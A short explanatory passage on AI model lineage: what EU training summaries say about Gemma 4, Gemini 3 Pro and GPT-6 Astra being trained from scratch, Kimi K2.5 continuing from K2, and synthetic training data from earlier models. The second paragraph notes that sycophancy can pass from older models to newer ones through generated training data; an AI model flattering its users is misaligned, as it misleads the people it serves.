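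Google's EU summary for Gemma 4, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), confirms that the model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. In their EU summaries, Google confirms the same for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. The three models' improvements over earlier generations therefore can't be credited to post-training alone. By contrast, Kimi K2.5's training continued from a Kimi K2 checkpoint, so the two models share much of their pre-training.

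A model trained from scratch can still inherit sycophancy and other behaviors from earlier models if they generated some of its training data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of Astra's training material, and NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Bolt partly on text from Kimi K3. A list of the new model's own training stages would not show where the inherited behaviors came from.
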